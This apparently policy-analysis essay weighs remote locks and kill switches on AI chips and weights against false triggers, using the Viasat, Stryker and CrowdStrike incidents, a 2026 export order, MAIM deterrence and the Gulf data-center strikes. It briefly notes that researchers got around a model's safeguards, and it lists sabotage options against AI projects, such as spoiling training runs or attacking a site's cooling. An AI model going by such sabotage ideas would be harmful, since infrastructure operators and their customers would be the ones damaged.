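On February 24, 2022, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The UK, the EU and the US blamed Russia, according to BTW Media.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the attackers got into the network staff used to manage the system through a misconfigured remote-access device. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect. The largest losses occurred over about 45 minutes.

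Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' software. The modems were carrying out commands from the system meant to control them, so checking their software for tampering would not have prevented the attack. Similarly, an attacker who took over an authorizer's systems could send commands that even a well-built chip would accept.

The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. One of them, the German manufacturer Enercon, lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating power in automatic mode, according to Power Technology, so the damage was limited. But it took almost eight weeks, until April 19, to reconnect more than 95 percent of them, as Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022) reports.

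A factory reset could fully restore the modems, but Viasat still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements in the first five weeks because that was often the quickest way to get customers back online. Even a reversible fault can be expensive if somebody has to visit or replace each device.

The damage was limited because Viasat's network was divided into sections and the attackers reached only one, used mainly by households. Viasat's government and aviation customers on the same satellite kept their service. Petrie's proposal to give each batch of chips a separate key would limit damage in the same way, but only if the systems that use those keys are separate too.

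An attack in March 2026 came even closer to turning a denial mechanism on its owner. Stryker, an American medical device maker, used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing employees' computers and phones. Intune can wipe devices remotely, for example after a theft. An unnamed source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used this feature to order a wipe of every connected device.

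Stryker's chief executive said the attack wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. Handala, an Iran-linked group, claimed responsibility and put the total at more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, but attackers often exaggerate. Ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks. Stryker told US regulators on April 9 that its factories were fully operational again and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results, according to MassDevice.

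Reber's post describes remote wiping as acceptable because it is optional software under the user's control. The Stryker attack suggests that user control offers less protection than Reber implies, since Stryker controlled its wiping feature until an attacker took it over. Software still has an advantage over hardware, because a company can turn off a dangerous feature later but can't remove a lock from a finished chip.

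### When nobody means any harm

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new threats. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released an update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

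CrowdStrike had a program that checked each update, but a bug in the program let bad data through. The company had good reason to trust the check, because it had stress-tested this type of update in March and had since released four of them without trouble. It released two more together in July, and one of them caused the crash.

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it didn't do this for these smaller updates, which it designed to answer new threats quickly. Afterward, it promised to send them to a small group first and to give customers more control over when they arrived. A licensing service could make routine changes in stages too. But an order to lock a site that is under attack can't wait for a trial run, so it would go out with less testing than a routine change.

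Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but many others needed repair. About 99 percent of the affected type of software was back online by July 29, ten days after the error, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion. This is a rough guide, because Parametrix sells insurance against such outages and published the figure five days after the CrowdStrike outage. It estimated an average loss of $6 million for a manufacturer and $143 million for an airline. Delta's chief executive said the outage cost the airline $500 million (Chapman, 2024, *Delta CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*), so losses from the same error can evidently differ greatly within an industry.

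### The June 2026 order

A government order can also affect much more than its stated target. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them, including foreign nationals inside the United States and those among Anthropic's own employees. The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

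Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called its breadth unprecedented.

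On June 26 the Commerce Department let a group of trusted US organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. A customer with staff in Canada had meanwhile sued to overturn the order.

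Anthropic kept the weights and stopped the models by no longer serving them, so this was not a case of denial against seizure. But the episode shows how a restriction can affect others when its operator can't limit it to the intended targets. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off both. An authorizer that couldn't tell a seized data center's chips from those of the data center next door would likewise have to disable both or neither.

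The effect also lasted beyond June 30. Fortune (2026) noted that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could complicate the company's plans to go public. Owners of chips with a lock might have trouble raising money for the same reason, even if nobody ever used the lock.

### How fast could the owner recover?

The cases differ a great deal in scale, and the largest was not the slowest to put right.

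| Case | Cause | Scale | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol, 2022 | Remote lock after looting | 27 machines taken; at least the harvesters locked | Looters still couldn't use them when CNN reported |
| Starlink, 2026 | Cutoff of unapproved terminals | All unregistered terminals in Ukraine | Russian troops turned to other equipment and workarounds |
| Viasat, 2022 | Enemy commands | Tens of thousands of modems | Days for the network; about eight weeks for most Enercon turbines |
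| Stryker, 2026 | Enemy commands, apparently through a wiping feature | 40,000 laptops, according to the company | Three to four weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Supplier's error | 8.5 million computers | Ten days for about 99 percent |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Government order | Everyone who used either model | 18 days until the order ended |

At Viasat, Stryker and CrowdStrike, one action from a central system quickly disabled thousands or millions of devices. Repairs took far longer because much of the work had to be done on the devices themselves. Licensed chips could recover faster, since the authorizer could restart them by sending them all new licenses. A two-day failure of the licensing service might then stop the chips for little more than two days. But this works only if the authorizer still has its keys and the chips are undamaged. If the mechanism destroyed the chips, the owner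 would have to wait for new ones, which could take months.

These six cases can't show how often false triggers happen, because they are well known for their dramatic outcomes, and nobody counts the attacks that failed or the updates that caused no trouble. Melitopol and Starlink show only that a lock can hamper a captor, since neither involved a data center or a state's engineers working on a captured chip for months.

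### When is the mechanism worth its risk?

An owner can compare the expected benefit of a denial mechanism with its expected cost. The mechanism pays if the yearly chance of a seizure, times the chance that the mechanism works, times the loss it would avert, is greater than the expected yearly damage from false triggers plus the running cost. In symbols:

**p × e × S > q × F + C**

- p is the chance of a seizure in a given year.
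- e is the chance that the mechanism works when a seizure happens.
- S is the loss that it averts if it works.
- q is the chance of a false trigger in a given year, from an enemy, an error or a mistaken order.
- F is the damage from a false trigger.
- C is the yearly cost of running the mechanism.

The left side of the rule covers failure on demand and the right side covers false triggers, so the rule quantifies both halves of the always/never requirement.

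To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose a site has a 0.2 percent chance of seizure each year, and the mechanism has a 50 percent chance of working and would avert a $100 billion loss if it did. The expected benefit is 0.002 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year.

Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a false trigger each year. If the mechanism destroys the chips and a false trigger costs $20 billion, the expected damage is $200 million a year. That is twice the $100 million a year the mechanism is worth, even before running costs. If the owner can reverse the effect and a false trigger costs only $1 billion, the expected damage is $10 million a year. The mechanism is then worth having if it costs less than $90 million a year to run.

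A captor might find a reversible lock easier to defeat, but on these figures the lock could be much less reliable and still be the better choice. If its chance of working fell from 50 to 25 percent, its expected benefit would be $50 million a year, still five times the expected damage. Before running costs, it would break even at 5 percent. The destructive mechanism would break even only if it worked every time and cost nothing to run, because its benefit would then equal the $200 million of expected damage.

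The loss averted, S, is smaller than the value of everything at the site, because an invader may still capture a working building and power connection. If the captor gets the chips working after a year, the lock has averted only that year's harm. S should include harm to other people only if F does too. A government that counts a captured model's use in cyberattacks in S would also have to count hospital patients harmed by a false trigger in F.

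The running cost can include lost sales. If a chipmaker sold $100 billion of chips a year (another invented figure) and distrust of the lock drove away 0.1 percent of those sales, it would lose $100 million in annual revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, but the loss of trust that concerns Nvidia could still determine the result.

### Which of these numbers does anyone know?

Nobody knows p, because no army has seized a frontier AI site. Nobody knows e either, since no AI chip with such a lock exists to test. S depends on who the captor is, what they would do with the chips or weights, and how soon a rival would have caught up anyway.

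The damage from a false trigger is easier to estimate, because outages happen often enough to study. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost $5.4 billion. If a false trigger cost the same and had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected damage would be $54 million a year. This is only a point of comparison, because a stopped data center would affect different customers in different ways. Engineers could also measure the running cost once they had built a working system.

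Uncertainty about p, the yearly chance of seizure, matters more for a destructive mechanism than for a reversible one. With the other invented figures unchanged and running costs left out, the destructive version is worth having only if p is above 0.4 percent, or once in 250 years. For the reversible version, the threshold is 0.02 percent, or once in 5,000 years. Experts could disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an invasion and still agree that a reversible lock is worth having.

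The chance of a false trigger is hard to measure because a good mechanism would rarely misfire. If a site ran for ten years without a false trigger, the true yearly chance could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An owner would need about 300 years of operation without a false trigger to show that the chance was below 1 percent. A hundred sites could accumulate that record in three years, but only if they failed independently. If they all got their licenses from the same authorizer, one error could stop them together, so three years without a false trigger would be much weaker evidence about future years.

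Sharing an authorizer also raises F, because customers may be able to move their work to another data center if one stops, but not if every data center stops at once.

Owners would learn little about enemy attacks from operating experience in any case. An enemy can time an attack for when an outage does the most harm, as the Viasat attackers did, whereas accidents happen at random. An owner who estimated q and F only from peacetime accidents would therefore probably set both too low for a war.

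## Would a denial mechanism deter an attack or invite one?

A denial mechanism can deter an attacker who wants to use the asset, because a successful attack would gain them nothing. An attacker who mainly wants the owner to lose the asset lacks that reason to hold back, and may find it easiest to attack by setting off a destructive mechanism. AI rivals could have either motive. China would have good use for captured AI chips because it is so short of them, but some strategists expect the great powers to sabotage each other's AI projects. When Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in March 2026, it was trying to damage them, not capture them.

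### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making its prize unobtainable. In 1959 the political scientist Glenn Snyder contrasted it with deterrence by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate. His *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) examines how deterrence, which influences an enemy's intentions, fits together with defense, which reduces what the enemy can do.

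Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, applies the distinction to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. NATO could deter an invasion by denial, with enough troops to hold the territory, or by punishment, with nuclear strikes. Nuclear strikes would do the Soviets far more harm than a failed invasion, but they could doubt that the United States would risk a nuclear exchange. They could more easily believe that NATO would defend the territory with troops.

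Yamashita also gives a formula by another political scientist, Alexander George. Put in words, deterrence is likely to succeed if the attacker believes that:

**chance of a response × harm from the response > chance of no response × benefit of attacking**

Suppose a successful seizure is worth 100 to an attacker, and a failed one would leave the attacker 25 worse off. Denial then deters the attack only if the attacker thinks it is more than 80 percent likely to work. If punishment would leave the attacker 900 worse off, any chance of punishment above 10 percent is enough to deter. A denial mechanism therefore has to look very reliable, and nobody can yet show that a lock on AI chips would be that reliable.

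In Snyder's kind of denial, an army that defends its territory successfully gets to keep it, so it wants to carry out the threat anyway. But an owner who destroys a data center loses it, so an attacker may doubt that the owner would go through with it, as critics of the "broken nest" proposal doubted that Taiwan would wreck its own chip factories. Threats to use a lock that the owner can undo, or to erase weights that are backed up elsewhere, are easier to believe because the owner would lose little by carrying them out.

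### What does the attacker want?

An attack can end with the attacker keeping the asset, the asset being destroyed, or the owner still having it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to three kinds of attacker, using invented values.

| What the attacker wants | Keep the asset | See it destroyed | Leave it with its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use it | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| To weaken the owner | 60 | 60 | 0 |
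| Both | 160 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose an attacker who seizes the site suffers losses and retaliation totaling 80, whatever they gain. Without a denial mechanism, an attacker who only wants to use the asset gains a net 20. One who only wants to weaken the owner would lose a net 20, so they stay away. One who wants both gains a net 80.

If the defender adds a destructive mechanism that works 90 percent of the time, an attacker who only wants to use the asset can expect 10 from a seizure. One who also wants to deprive the defender of it can expect 70. Both payoffs are below the cost of the attack, so the mechanism deters both attackers.

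But a denial mechanism also creates a new way to attack. Suppose an attacker can fake the signs of a seizure at a cost of 10, which is low because nobody could prove who did it, and the fake triggers the mechanism half the time. If the attacker values the owner's loss at 60, the expected gain is 30, which is more than the cost. An attacker who only wants to weaken the owner, and who would have stayed away without the mechanism, now has a reason to attack.

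A reversible lock removes most of the attacker's reward for causing a false trigger. If a false trigger stops the site for two days, and those two days are worth 6 to the attacker, the attacker gains 3 on average from an attempt that costs 10. The lock still deters a seizure as long as the captor can't undo it.

Even a destructive mechanism helps a saboteur only if setting it off is cheaper, safer or more thorough than the alternatives. A state willing to openly bomb a data center gains little by tricking the owner into destroying it. The trick is most useful to a state that wants the data center destroyed but fears retaliation, and a nuclear power attacking another nuclear power would have good reason to fear it.

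### Would China rather have the chips or see them gone?

Chinese AI developers would benefit from more chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. They found that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

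*Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research institute Epoch AI's data center directory, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 by early 2028. An attacker who seized 100,000 H100s in working order would gain more computing power than Huawei's largest known site has today.

The shortage extends well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, mainly because export controls limit its expansion. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors keeping those controls, calculated that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

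These estimates suggest that captured chips would be valuable, but they don't show whether China would use force to get them. Smuggling is much cheaper than invasion, and the US prosecutions suggest that smuggling is the usual route. A lock that disables smuggled chips would therefore deny China something it is known to want.

The same shortage gives China a reason to want American chips destroyed, because destroying a rival's chips narrows the gap faster than building more. China probably belongs in the table's last row, with reasons both to acquire the chips and to destroy them. Which motive is stronger could change over time. Extra chips are useful in an ordinary commercial race, but if China's leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, stopping it would matter more to them than acquiring chips.

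### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would act on that fear by disabling any project that came too close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They would do so because a state that had superintelligence alone might be able to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

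They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data center's cooling or power.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They consider mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the default because frontier AI depends on a few huge sites that are hard to protect. Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Building such sites underground could take three to five times as long.

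If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, AI rivals will often be saboteurs, and a destructive denial mechanism would give them another way to escalate. Setting it off could do as much damage as a missile while looking like an accident. However, Hendrycks and colleagues do favor some shared means of shutdown. They suggest "joint off-switches" that would let several states stop AI projects together, and chips that disable themselves when a license expires, to discourage smuggling.

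Whether rivals would really behave this way is disputed. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, using China and the United States as the example, and gives each a rough probability:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China would attack, delaying American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
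- If it did, the United States would back down and not risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as predicted. The first two, which multiply to 42 percent, matter most to an owner deciding on a denial mechanism, because an attack would do damage whether or not the United States then backed down. The figures are one person's judgment, but they suggest taking sabotage seriously without treating it as inevitable.

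Critics have challenged every step, including whether China would see the danger in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's program. However, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare attacks, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones.

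China might also not know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI progress has no such line, and the United States could expand its training runs a little at a time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also notes that proposals to bomb a rogue data center assume outsiders can spot a dangerous level of progress and stop it there. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that once AI systems take over AI research, the final stage might last only days or weeks.

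Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put that stage at months to years, and that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since states may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

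The target might also refuse to stop its AI program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a country loses about as much by giving up its program as by having a rival destroy it, so the country may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the program and force the country to spend money on protection.

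A saboteur mostly gains time. If the total computing power of Nvidia's chips keeps doubling every ten months, the next ten months' production will equal everything already installed. An owner who lost every chip could then return to its old total within ten months if the factories kept running and it had somewhere to put the new chips. A state that thinks the next ten months will be decisive could still see that delay as enough reason to attack.

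A defender can also apply Snyder's idea to sabotage by keeping spare capacity and good backups, which deny a saboteur the result it wants, much as a lock denies a thief the use of the chips. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring attacks by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

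However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. For the same reason, Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

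A denial mechanism would probably contribute little to that pressure, because rivals could still copy weights over a network or disrupt a training run.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, as AWS confirmed in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

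Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including the use of Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. Outsiders have not established whether the strikes affected that work. The claim that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site comes from an Iranian news agency, and AWS declined to comment on it.

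Iran attacked AWS data centers in the UAE with drones and sent no troops, so it could not have been trying to take the chips. A denial mechanism would not have deterred the attack and might have made the damage worse. One of the three groups of data centers kept working. If Amazon had installed a mechanism that destroyed chips at the first sign of attack, it could have lost that group too. A lock that resets when the power fails would have caused less harm, but Amazon would have needed new licenses to restart even the undamaged chips.

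Backups were much more useful. In September, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the damaged UAE data center groups, and its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline. Most customers had recovered by moving to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

Iran then threatened a site built specifically for AI. On April 3, a Revolutionary Guard officer released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) explains that Iran would strike if the United States bombed Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. Iran did not carry out the strike, according to Help Net Security.

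In Snyder's terms, this was deterrence by punishment. Iran threatened the data center to make the United States fear losing it, and a mechanism that destroyed the site would only have inflicted that loss sooner. An open attack was also cheap. An analyst cited by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. So an attacker in Iran's position hardly needs to trick the owner into destroying the site.

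### Could denial make a conflict worse?

Preparing to deny an asset can look like preparing for war. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of a country hardening its data centers could make rivals fear that it is seeking dominance. They cite missile defense as evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union came to believe that a country protected from retaliation might strike first, and they agreed to limit such defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Applying this argument to denial mechanisms is conjecture, because a lock on chips does not protect a data center from missiles.

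The timing of a denial mechanism probably matters more than its type. A lock that manufacturers fit to every chip years before a crisis is unlikely to alarm anyone much. During a standoff, moving chips out of a threatened country, flying engineers home or erasing the weights at one site would look much more like the start of a war. An owner could explain such steps publicly, but a rival might not believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that making a rival even modestly more confident that it would be safe might be enough to avert a preventive war.

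A denial mechanism can also encourage a surprise attack, because an attacker who wants the asset has to arrive before the owner acts. Japan's paratroopers at Palembang and Germany's rush toward Maikop are examples. Model weights would create the same incentive, since a captor who arrives before the owner erases them gets everything. Licensed chips would create a weaker incentive, because the licenses will run out however quickly the captor arrives. An attacker might target the authorizer first, but that is conjecture, since no such authorizer exists.

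Governments do consider attacking a rival before it becomes too strong, but they can decide against it even when they think the rival is about to become much more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place.

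An owner could mistake a false trigger for an enemy attack. The Viasat attack and CrowdStrike's error both disabled huge numbers of devices so quickly that customers could not have told from the speed alone which was an act of war. An owner whose chips all stopped at once during a crisis would naturally suspect the enemy. Delaney notes that an attack on AI infrastructure may seem more serious than the attacker intended because the economy and the military both depend on it.

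The claim that suspicion would lead to retaliation is conjecture. None of the accidental shutdowns described here, including the one caused by CrowdStrike's error, led a country to strike back by mistake. A government could reduce the risk by keeping a reliable record of why each chip stopped and not retaliating until someone had checked it. But the difficulty of telling faults from attacks could also help a real attacker, whose sabotage might be mistaken for a fault.

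The evidence is strongest for harm to third countries. Kahn reports that the strikes on AWS interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the Gulf. Banks and ride-hailing companies share commercial cloud infrastructure with the Pentagon, so an attack on one customer's computing can stop another's. A denial mechanism that shut down the same buildings would have affected the same customers, even without a drone strike.

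Nobody knows how a country would react if a foreign lock shut down computing it relied on. It might blame the invader or the foreign government that controlled the lock. A lock that could stop only one customer's chips would reduce the danger, but the Gulf attacks provide no evidence on whether this would work, because drones can't single out one customer's chips.

### Should the owner announce the mechanism?

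A denial mechanism can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. As Yamashita explains, a state that wants to deter another must have the means and the will to act, and must communicate both. The American and British plan to deny Middle Eastern oil was secret even from the host governments, so it could have deterred the Soviets only if their spies had discovered it. Even if the plan didn't deter an invasion, it might still have kept the oil from them afterward.

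Announcing the lock also shows the enemy what to attack. The enemy can look for the authorizer, the people who can give the order, and the places where they keep the keys. It can prepare a way around the lock before seizing anything, or plan to trigger it.

How much disclosure weakens a denial mechanism depends on its design. Demolition charges are much easier to defeat if the attacker knows where they are. A lock based on digital signatures doesn't need a secret design, because the signing key isn't in the chip. The lock's owner could publish the design and invite outsiders to test it, which would also help persuade an attacker that it works. The owner could still keep secret where the signing keys are and who holds them.

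Deciding how much to disclose about the trigger is harder. An attacker who knows which signs set off the mechanism can fake or avoid them. But if nobody outside knows, a rival could set it off unintentionally, for instance with a military exercise. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some ambiguity about what would provoke sabotage, alongside continuing talks between governments. Governments can use such talks to clarify a vague threat before anyone acts on it, but not in the seconds before an automatic mechanism fires, so ambiguity is safer when a person has to give the order.

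Some denial mechanisms become known without an announcement. ASML and TSMC have never confirmed reports that they can shut off Taiwan's chip machines, yet an invader has to allow for the possibility. This may deter an attack slightly without harming either company, but an attacker who doubts the reports cannot check them and may gamble that they are false.

An owner who announces a lock would benefit from announcing the backups too. A thief would then know that stolen chips won't work, and a saboteur would know that the owner can soon run the same model somewhere else.

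## Who could order denial, and who would bear the loss?

No single party can safely hold the power to deny AI chips or weights to a captor. The owner can act quickly but may not want to, while a government has more reason to act but could abuse the power in more ways. Researchers have suggested sharing the power among several governments, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. The recent US bills on chips and AI shutdown don't require protection against seizure. After the Second World War, US and British oil companies had no lasting legal right to payment for plants their own side had destroyed.

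### Comparing the possible authorizers

The table compares five possible authorizers. Its entries are judgments, because nobody has yet run a licensing system for AI chips.

| Authorizer | How fast could it act? | How could it abuse the power? | Would buyers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Within minutes, if the captor doesn't hold its decision-makers | Cutting off tenants in a dispute | Yes |
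| Chipmaker | Within hours of learning about the seizure | Putting pressure on customers | Reluctantly, while they have no good alternative |
| Owner's government | Hours to days, though it may have early warning of an invasion | Using chips as leverage in trade or foreign policy | Some allies might; rivals wouldn't |
| Host government | Quickly in a raid, but not if it is the captor or has fallen | Putting pressure on foreign companies | Local buyers might; foreign owners would worry |
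| Several governments jointly | Probably the slowest to decide | Harder for one member to abuse, depending on the voting rule | Probably more than one foreign government |

The owner is the obvious choice to order the erasure of weights, because it knows where the copies are and a mistaken order would mainly hurt the owner itself. Requiring two people to approve an erasure could delay it, though. But an owner is a poor choice for stopping chip diversion, because a smuggler who buys the chips becomes their owner and would keep licensing them.

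A chipmaker could refuse a usage license to a suspicious new owner, and it can impose conditions on customers without a law. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software monitors chips but does not lock them. A sales contract could also require a usage license.

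Chipmakers may not want to catch smugglers, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A chipmaker that could lock its chips could also use the lock against a customer who was late with a payment or had started buying from a competitor. Nvidia has compared buying a chip with a kill switch to buying a car where "the dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

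The owner's government is likely to know most about a coming invasion, but if it could order denial, foreign buyers would fear losing their chips in an unrelated dispute. The US took 18 days to reverse its June 2026 order, which had led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. Giving the power to an American chipmaker would do little to reassure these buyers, because the company would have to obey a lawful order from Washington.

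A host government could respond quickly to a raid on its own territory. As the only authorizer, it would be useless against expropriation, because it would be the one seizing the assets. An occupying army could also force the government's officials to keep signing licenses.

The authorizer's speed matters most when licenses are short. Suppose a captor keeps a site connected, so its chips keep renewing their licenses until the authorizer refuses. With seven-day licenses, the captor gets up to seven days of use if an owner refuses at once, and up to nine if a government takes two days to decide. With one-day licenses, the same delay triples the captor's maximum use, from one day to three.

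### How would joint control work?

Ansari reviews proposals in which a large training run could start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, much as two people must agree to launch a nuclear weapon. The flexHEG study suggests that operating licenses could require approval from all or a majority of a set of governments. Sharing the power would answer what Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement, the political one that many countries would refuse to give one foreign party that much leverage over their computing.

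But Ansari finds that plans for sharing authority over disablement have been "proposed conceptually but not designed in detail". Joint approval for training runs also has no working prototype. Its designers would still have to decide who signs, how the parties manage their keys, and what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

The voting rule would largely determine who could abuse the system. If *n* governments share control and a license needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five governments, the choices look like this:

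| Signatures needed for a license | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Governments a captor must control to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

One arrangement Ansari mentions would require a consensus of independent jurisdictions before anyone could disable a chip. This would reassure buyers, because no single government could cut them off. But as in the first row of the table, one signature would be enough to keep the chips running. An invader that captured one member's government, or was itself a member, could keep using the chips indefinitely.

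Requiring every government to sign has the opposite problem, because any one of them could shut down everyone's chips by refusing. A compromise is to require a majority. Suppose the United States, the host country and a third country share control, and a license needs two signatures. The United States could not cut off the host on its own, and an invader who forced the host to sign would still need another signature. If the host expropriated an American data center, the third country would decide whether the chips kept working, so both the United States and the host would have to trust it.

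The members would also need to decide how to count a government that doesn't respond. If they counted silence as consent, a captor could gain a vote by cutting a government's communications. Counting it as a refusal is safer against seizure, but a broken connection could then help stop the chips, so the licenses would have to last long enough for the members to repair it.

For exported chips, the most promising arrangement seems to be requiring a majority that includes the host and at least one country both sides trust. Governments cannot adopt this yet, and it may get harder to negotiate. Ansari warns that controls built into chips are practical only while a few companies make the most advanced chips, and that this period may end before the technology is ready.

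### What would the Chip Security Act do?

The Chip Security Act would help the US government find smuggled chips but would not require a way to disable them. As of December 5, 2026, it was close to passing but not yet law.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law if it stays in the final text.

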